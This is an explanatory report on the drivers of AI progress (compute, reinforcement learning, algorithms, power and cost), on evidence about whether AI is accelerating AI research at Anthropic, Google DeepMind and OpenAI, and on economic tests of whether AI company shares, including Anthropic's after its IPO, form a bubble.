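Developers have scaled up pretraining by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

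Pretraining can't explain all the progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Those scores appear to be on the ECI's scale, where models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the training stage that makes a model more likely to repeat successful attempts at a task. Nobody outside the companies has a reliable estimate of how fast the compute used for reinforcement learning is growing. The philosopher Toby Ord guessed in October 2025 that this compute had grown about a millionfold from a tiny base.

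Reinforcement learning also taught models to use more computation to improve their answers. On OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in that computation raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Unlike the cost of training, this cost recurs with every answer. Chip makers are helping to meet it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the cost of a task grew faster than the length of tasks that models can do, progress would soon become unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that such cost growth probably doesn't explain most of the recent progress.

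Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but estimates of the yearly saving vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arrives at 16- to 60-fold by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

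Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure directly how much compute better data and model designs save. They trained small models on every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these are about a 44-fold reduction in six years, or less than twofold a year.

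The low figure may come from the size of the experiments, which used about two millionths of one percent of the compute of a modern training run. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest run Epoch AI knew of when it made that estimate. Some algorithms help more as training runs get bigger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, and they traced much of the rest to such algorithms. If they are right, a halt in compute growth would also remove part of the gain from algorithms.

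### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish their pretraining loss, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. These losses are lower than those from DeepMind's formula because code is easier to predict than ordinary text. The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

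| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline should slow instead. With compute growing fivefold a year, DeepMind's formula implies that each year's fall should be about a fifth smaller than the last. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in five to six months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one.

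The forum user gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research and unused computing power almost at once. This fits the record fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the slow pace and less than a third of the fast one. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the fall should slow in 2027.

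The measurement also relies on a small sample of code, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Training a model on more code will make it better at predicting code without a matching gain elsewhere. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the prediction loss of Anthropic's models has fallen over time too, but companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so nobody can compare the two curves directly. The record is good evidence that pretraining still works, but it gives little reason to expect the 2026 pace to last.

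### Power, chips, data and cost

The inputs are growing at different rates, and the differences become very large over a few years. The table below lists Epoch's growth rates, and the last column shows the total growth if each rate continued for four years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5× | 625× |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5× | 150× |
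| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 39× |
| Power for the largest training runs (forecast) | 2.2–2.9× | 23–71× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5× |

The computing power used in training runs is growing fivefold each year, and the share of a year's new chips that a run needs is doubling. At that rate, a run that used 2% of new chips would need 64% five years later, and developers also need chips to serve their customers. Training for longer can postpone the problem, but growth has to slow eventually.

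The cost of computing may slow capability growth sooner. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, its annual spending would rise from about $40 billion to $640 billion in two years. By comparison, *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of four of the largest US technology companies at $720 billion to $740 billion.

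*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 report by Epoch, concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. A run of that size would take 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach this limit by early 2029.

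The world has enough electricity for data centres, but getting a lot of it to one place quickly is difficult. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a little under 3% of world consumption. But Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and today's largest data centres are only approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Sterling reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that US data centres will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028.

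Some AI hardware is already arriving before it can be used. Sterling cites a Business Insider report, based on emails from August, that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia equipment before it could deploy it, and about $3 billion more each month. Amazon says it routinely holds equipment near its sites, but has not disclosed how much is in storage or for how long. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, instead of the more than $50 billion it had forecast, because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. The IEA also expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

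Longer lead times slow the growth of compute without stopping it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build. If a tenfold increase in compute takes two years to build instead of one, growth drops from tenfold a year to about threefold. So far, builders have moved faster than some of Epoch's examples suggested. Epoch once listed Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it to have more than twice the computing power of today's largest data centre by January 2028.

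Data is harder to forecast. In a 2024 report, Epoch expected developers to reach a "data wall" for text in about five years, according to The Decoder. Under DeepMind's formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.77, barely better than the 1.80 of the trillion-parameter model. But the formula's constants describe one kind of data, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that developers have gained a lot by improving their data. Developers can also use models to write new training text or generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

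### The case for a plateau

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than the company had hoped, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall. OpenAI's loss record now suggests that the reports were right about its pretraining, which barely improved until 2026. But reasoning models were arriving at the same time, and progress on most of Epoch's measures of capability sped up.

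In October 2025, Ord argued that this second source of progress would run out too. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that raising a test score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute in reinforcement learning, but only 100 times the compute when the model is answering. The early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning began at about 1% of the compute used for pretraining. By July 2025, the two were about equal for Grok 4, according to xAI's chart. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is not feasible.

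His cost calculations still look sound, but the slowdown he expected had not arrived by November 2026, when METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months. One reason is that pretraining, which he thought had stalled, started to improve again. His estimate of efficiency was also based mainly on one kind of mathematics test, and developers may since have found better ways to use the compute.

Reinforcement learning may speed up each company's progress only once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, with fairly steady progress before and after each change. If so, the industry should not expect reinforcement learning to double the pace again, but capabilities would still grow steadily rather than plateau.

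In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed that METR's time horizons were growing exponentially, arguing that an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, could fit the same data. Any S-curve looks exponential at first, so their warning about extrapolation was fair. The measurements since then, 12 hours in March and 27 in November, show no sign of levelling off.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, argued instead in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field now needed new ideas, because models generalise much worse than people do. He thought a hundred times more compute would help but would not transform everything. The progress of 2026 counts against his view if it came from scale, but gw attributes it to two years of accumulated research as well as unused computing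 power. Sutskever's point about generalisation has held up better, since models that can prove famous conjectures still failed to meet Epoch's standard on any of its staff's own tasks.

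## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If progress now depends more on new ideas, as Sutskever thinks, it matters a great deal whether AI can help find them. AI companies are aiming for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps build a better one. Experts disagree about how close this is. *When AI Builds AI*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's report on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes a split between those who expect fully automated AI research and those who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

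### The feedback loop and its condition

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The loop begins when a company's models take over some of this work, so that its researchers can test more ideas in a month. Some of the ideas lead to better algorithms, which let the company train a more capable model on the same chips. The company then uses the new model for research, where it can do more than the old one. Many copies can work at once, day and night, if there is enough compute to run them.

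The loop may not speed up progress, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose each improvement takes *d* times as much work as the one before, and each better model makes research *s* times as fast. The next improvement then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *s* is greater than *d*. The table shows how long each doubling of capability takes if the first takes 12 months and *d* is 1.5.

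| Effect of each new model on research speed | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast (*s* = 2) | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| A fifth faster (*s* = 1.2) | 12 months | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |

AI helps with research in both rows, and each model helps more than the last. By the fourth doubling in the second row, research is 73% faster than at the start, yet the doubling takes almost twice as long. So even if a company proves that AI speeds up its researchers, its progress may not compound.

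A single jump in research speed is not enough either. If a new model doubled the speed and later models added nothing, the second doubling would take 9 months and the third 13.5. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that companies used to offset the growing difficulty of research by hiring more people and buying more chips. At a faster pace, they use up the easy ideas sooner while the number of human staff grows no faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace.

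### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The five weeks of coding shrink to half a week, but the other five weeks remain. The project now takes 5.5 weeks, so the work as a whole is about 1.8 times faster. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the total becomes

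1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. With *p* at one half, even instant coding could only double the speed. Coding now takes up just 9% of the project, so making it faster still would hardly help. OpenAI expects the same in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking a growing share of its researchers' effort. The limit is less strict in practice, because researchers with cheap code can run experiments that they would otherwise have skipped, although these are probably worth less than the ones they would have run anyway.

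Progress also depends on more than researchers' labour. If training compute and better algorithms each supplied half the growth in capability, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model in which the two matter equally and compute for experiments is fixed, the rate of progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

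Cotra uses this method to estimate that AI must multiply researchers' labour by four to nine to double overall progress, and perhaps by ten once the easy ideas have run out. A tenfold increase means that every researcher does everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading, which is much harder to achieve than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about twelve, but METR's 2025 trial with software developers gives reason to doubt such self-reports. Someone who doesn't believe that AI has made researchers ten times faster should attribute less of any doubling in progress to AI.

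### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from a METR study of Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

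The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this is because either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

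The evidence for a speed-up is weaker if only public models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that their scores could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't test those models. The result also surprised close observers such as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

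METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Compute for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to give them more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. His calculation uses a formula from Greenblatt:

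progress on algorithms ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress doubles if labour and research compute both double, but becomes only about 1.5 times as fast if labour alone doubles. This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, though its strength depends on how much faster research compute has grown than it did before October 2025, because the old pace of progress already reflects growth at the old rate. Epoch's estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year makes a large increase plausible, but that spending also pays for serving customers.

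These disagreements leave a wide range of estimates for AI's contribution. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI supplies half of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.2 times as fast. Both would be real contributions, but 1.2 is far too small to justify talk of an explosion.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had agreed to this but kept the right to disclose that it had happened. Readers must therefore take METR's public conclusions partly on trust, though METR has earned some by publishing the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The missing evidence might not settle the question anyway, since METR writes that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations".

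### What Anthropic's threshold announcement meant

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that it has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from compute or other inputs. Because an expected doubling counts, Anthropic can meet the threshold before any doubling has happened.

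In early November Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement was therefore mainly a forecast. The filing was also meant to help sell shares, and investors may pay more for a company whose progress is accelerating, though Anthropic could face lawsuits if the filing misled them.

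Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In August its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just under 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The estimates are too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be technically meaningful, and it mattered only because the policy sets its threshold at 2.

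### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI R&D as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

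On 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the remarks and defines the term broadly, as techniques that let AI systems help improve later versions of themselves. That definition includes an agent that finds a bug in a training program.

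The two statements are compatible. If AI doubled the speed of a quarter of the work, the whole would go about 14% faster. An executive could reasonably call that major, and a noisy index could easily fail to show it. Google may also have gained more from AI in the weeks between the two statements. Kavukcuoglu also linked self-improvement to a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. The October report is better evidence because it addressed the speed of the whole process, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of product launches.

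OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use AI. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The typical researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. The totals for agent hours count failed work the same as successful work. Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly as well. It expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. AI-assisted research could explain the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but the company may just have been catching up.

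### Experiments, compute and judgment

People who expect the loop to stay weak think that the parts of research AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. A training run that takes two months still takes two months when an agent writes the code in an afternoon. Researchers also seem to have more ideas than compute to test them. For security reasons, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run the Astra model in August, and the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving compute to other models. If they had been short of ideas, more of the chips would have stood idle.

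Judgment may be another bottleneck. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, and people still decide which results to pursue. Similarly, METR found that none of the tests its models designed were useful. An agent with poor judgment can also worsen the compute shortage by running uninformative experiments.

The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If a model catches a bug before a training run starts, it saves the whole cost of the run. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If that skill improves, researchers will make more discoveries with the same chips. But choosing between two ideas someone else proposed is much easier than deciding what to work on.

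Much of the disagreement is about how far labour can replace compute. In the coding example, faster coding could at most double the overall speed. Greenblatt's formula has no such limit, and each tenfold increase in labour makes progress on algorithms about 3.5 times as fast with no additional compute. The formula is probably reasonable for modest increases in labour but probably overestimates the effect of enormous ones, since a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster would spend almost all their time waiting for results.

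Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best available answer to the sceptics, because METR saw internal data that the sceptics have not. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether METR looked for the right ones.

Anthropic's scores over the next year should help distinguish a single, lasting increase in the pace of progress from compounding progress. If AI has raised the pace once, the index should gain about as much in the year to October 2027 as in the year before, or less if ideas are getting harder to find. If progress is compounding, the index should gain clearly more, and the extra gain should be larger than growth in research compute can explain.

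## What a bubble is and how economists test for one

Shares can cost too much however fast AI improves. Economists write the price of a share as

*P* = *F* + *B*

where *F* is the fundamental value, meaning what the company's expected future cash flows are worth today, and *B* is the bubble. Anyone can look up *P*. But *F* depends on forecasts and on the return that investors require, so an estimate of *B* is only as good as the estimate of *F* behind it.

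### Bubbles among rational investors

A bubble doesn't require foolish investors. In 1982 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described one in which every buyer knows that the price is above the fundamental value and still has a good reason to buy. Suppose investors require a return of *r* a year, and the bubble has a chance *q* of bursting each year and falling to zero. While it survives, it must grow each year by a factor of

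(1 + *r*)/(1 − *q*)

because the gains in good years have to make up for the risk of a burst. With *r* at 8% and *q* at 10%, this is 1.08/0.9, or growth of 20% a year. A buyer has a 90% chance of seeing the bubble grow by 20% and a 10% chance of losing it all, which averages out at the required 8%.

Such a bubble has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If it does, it grows about sixfold, while the fundamental value of a share that pays no dividends and returns 8% a year roughly doubles. A share with $100 of fundamental value and a $10 bubble would then have $216 of fundamental value and a $62 bubble. A riskier bubble has to grow faster. If *q* is 25%, it has to grow 44% a year. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that a bubble's chance of survival could depend on its age or size. If bubbles become more likely to burst as they age,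 prices rise fastest just before they collapse.

A rational bubble can't exist on an asset with a known end date. The last owner would pay only for the income the asset has left to give, the owner before that would expect this, and so on back to the present. In 2016 Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel used this to test for rational bubbles in housing. They compared permanently owned homes in Britain and Singapore with similar homes on leases of more than 700 years. Only the permanently owned homes could carry a rational bubble, but they sold for about the same price as the leased ones, even when many people thought housing was in a bubble. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) cites this study as evidence against rational bubbles. The study covers houses rather than shares, but it makes other explanations of bubbles more attractive.

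### Optimism, credit and learning

Behavioural accounts explain bubbles by investors' mistakes and disagreements. In their review of the evidence on AI, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) list several causes, including overconfidence and expecting recent gains to continue. Disagreement matters most when pessimists can't easily bet against a share. If half of investors think a share is worth $50 and half think it is worth $150, the pessimists don't buy it, and the optimists may push the price close to $150 even though the average estimate is $100.

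The economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger thought credit was central to bubbles. A new technology opens up real opportunities, and lenders finance people who want to profit from them. Rising prices make the borrowers look safer, so lenders offer more. Falling prices reverse the process. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $80 of borrowed money loses half of their own $20 if the price falls by 10%, and may have to sell, which pushes the price down further. Wang and Chen point out that households have not borrowed heavily to join the AI boom the way they did before housing crashes, but say the credit account becomes more relevant as AI companies take on debt.

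Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explain a boom and crash without relying on irrationality or credit. At first only a few small firms use a new technology, so its failure would barely affect the wider economy, and investors can spread the risk by holding many other shares. Good news at this stage raises expected profits and share prices. But it also makes the whole economy more likely to come to depend on the technology. A disappointment would then hurt almost every investment at once, so investors demand a higher return for the risk, which lowers what future profits are worth today.

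For example, a firm that investors expect to pay $100 in ten years is worth $56 at a required return of 6%. If good news doubles the expected payment to $200, the value rises to $112. If more good news then raises the expected payment to $220 but the required return rises to 10%, the value falls to $85. (This ignores the time that passes in between.) No investor has made a mistake, and none could have predicted the fall, because nobody knew beforehand that the technology would succeed.

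Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the crash depends on an unrealistic assumption. In the version with a crash, the economy can adopt the technology only on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely outcome from no adoption ever to immediate adoption, and risk jumps. When the economy can adopt at any time, risk rises smoothly and share prices climb throughout, except under extreme assumptions.

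They also looked for the model's distinctive pattern, in which prices fall while expected profits are still rising. The dot-com crash didn't fit this pattern, because profits fell sharply along with prices. As of March 2026, AI companies' profits and share prices were rising together. The model shows that a crash could follow good news about AI, but this evidence makes it an unlikely explanation for one.

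### What happened after 40 sharp rises

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. If people could, shares that had risen steeply should earn unusually low returns afterwards.

Greenwood and colleagues tested this on American industries from 1926 to 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40, the industry then crashed, which they defined as a fall of at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. The table gives the share of cases that ended in a crash, with a second sample from other countries as a check.

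| Rise over two years | US industries | Sectors in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| All periods, whatever the rise | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Even so, the average return after a rise of 100% was not especially low. The 40 American industries gained an average of 7% over the next year and lost that gain in the second. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained 46%. Fama was therefore right about average returns, but a steep rise still predicts a much higher risk of a crash. It is hard to profit from this risk, because even the industries that crashed rose by another 30% on average before they peaked. Anyone who bet against them at once would first have lost a lot of money.

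These percentages come from few independent events. Four of the 40 cases were parts of the dot-com boom, and the 80% figure represents 12 crashes out of 15. The international sample supports the general pattern, though many of its booms happened in several countries at once.

Some features of a boom helped predict a crash. In the industries that crashed, prices had become more volatile and had risen at an accelerating rate, newer firms had outperformed older ones, and companies had sold more new shares. Sales growth did not help identify which American booms would crash, so fast-growing revenue at AI companies is less reassuring than it sounds. The warning about new shares seems to apply now. According to figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the three largest stock-market debuts in history, those of Anthropic, SpaceX and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix,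 all took place between June and November 2026. However, the measure covers whole industries, so three giant offerings are only a rough match for it.

### Tests for explosive prices

Statistical tests look for the accelerating growth that a rational bubble would produce. A simple version fits the equation

*x*ₜ = *μ* + *δ* *x*ₜ₋₁ + noise

where *x*ₜ is today's price, *x*ₜ₋₁ is the previous one and *μ* is a constant. If *δ* is 1, the average change is the same whether the share costs $100 or $200. If *δ* is 1.03, a $100 share tends to gain $3 from this term and a $200 share $6, so each rise leads to a larger one. Economists call this explosive. They repeat the test over many stretches of time and date the start of a bubble to when the evidence for a *δ* above 1 passes a threshold.

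Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, used the most common version of the test, known as PSY. They found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq index and in all of the "Magnificent Seven" American technology companies except Apple. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), found that the exuberance was concentrated in a few shares, such as Nvidia. People who own index funds may therefore be less diversified than they think.

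But volatile prices can make a test detect a bubble where there is none. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adjusted an older test for changing volatility and applied both versions to 12 technology and chip companies. For the period from 2022 to 2026, the older test found a bubble in 11 of them and the adjusted test in six. The adjusted test found bubbles that began in September or October 2025 and were still under way in Alphabet, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron. It found none in the Nasdaq index.

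The adjusted results are not very precise either. For most of the companies, the 95% confidence interval for *δ* included 1, and only Micron's was entirely above it. The test also dates the collapse of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024. A "collapse" in such a test means that the explosive growth has stopped, which can happen without a crash in the price. By Sarkar and Wells's figures, Nvidia's share price was $147 that November, up from $18 in January 2023.

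A more basic problem is that profits can grow explosively too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets with no bubble, in which a new technology raised dividend growth for some years and then faded. PSY should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% to 100%, depending on how they measured prices.

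Chen and colleagues then used productivity, patents and investment in information technology to estimate how much of the Nasdaq's level could be explained by technology, and tested the rest for explosive growth. They found it from December 1999 to March 2000, during the dot-com boom, but not during the AI boom from 2020 to 2025.

This is weak evidence against an AI bubble. The method barely detected the dot-com bubble, even at a lenient threshold, and missed it when the researchers fitted the model to slightly different years. It also counts investment as a sign of value, and in the equation for the AI period, a 10% rise in technology investment raises the estimated fundamental value by about 23%. If companies build too many data centres, the wasted spending therefore makes share prices look better justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can feed back into these measures and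 don't claim to have ruled out speculation.

### What Anthropic's share price assumes

An alternative is to work out what a company would have to earn to justify its price. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO and began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares closed that day at $97.17, which ABC News says values the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

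An investor who wants 10% a year needs Anthropic to be worth about $4.5 trillion in ten years ($1.75 trillion × 1.1¹⁰). If investors then pay 20 times annual earnings, Anthropic must earn about $227 billion a year. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs annual revenue of about $760 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to roughly $70 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by about 27% a year for a decade. Amazon's revenue grew by about 21% a year between 2015 and 2025, from $107 billion to a little over $700 billion.

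The next table shows the annual revenue Anthropic would need in ten years for different required returns and profit margins. The yearly growth needed to reach that revenue is in brackets.

| Required return | 20% margin | 30% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $945 billion (30%) | $630 billion (25%) | $470 billion (21%) |
| 10% | $1,135 billion (32%) | $760 billion (27%) | $570 billion (23%) |
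| 12% | $1,360 billion (35%) | $905 billion (29%) | $680 billion (26%) |

Within these ranges, the margin affects the revenue needed more than the required return does. A laboratory's margin depends heavily on what it pays for computing and on whether competitors force it to cut prices. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic issues no new shares. If the number of shares grew by 2% a year, the revenue needed in the central case would rise to about $920 billion.

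Small differences in expected growth lead to very different estimates of how much of Anthropic's price is a bubble. An investor who expects its revenue to grow 22% a year, reaching $500 billion in ten years, would value the company at about $1.16 trillion and conclude that a third of its price is a bubble. An investor who expects 27% growth would see no bubble, and nobody can yet show which forecast is right.

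Even the current market value is uncertain. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a much lower total at almost the same share price, perhaps because the two reports count different sets of shares. At $1.3 trillion, the required growth falls to about 23% a year. Anthropic's value also dropped from $2.01 trillion to $1.75 trillion between the opening trade and the close, though sensible forecasts of its 2036 revenue probably didn't change that much in an afternoon.

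### Why the answer differs between companies

Wang and Chen argue that AI has "localized bubble dynamics", with earnings supporting some kinds of company much better than others. Chip makers have the strongest support because they already sell huge quantities at high margins. Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter in early 2026. On the day of Anthropic's debut, Nvidia's market value was $3.6 trillion, about 11 times its annualized revenue for that quarter, while Anthropic's was about 25 times its own annualized revenue.

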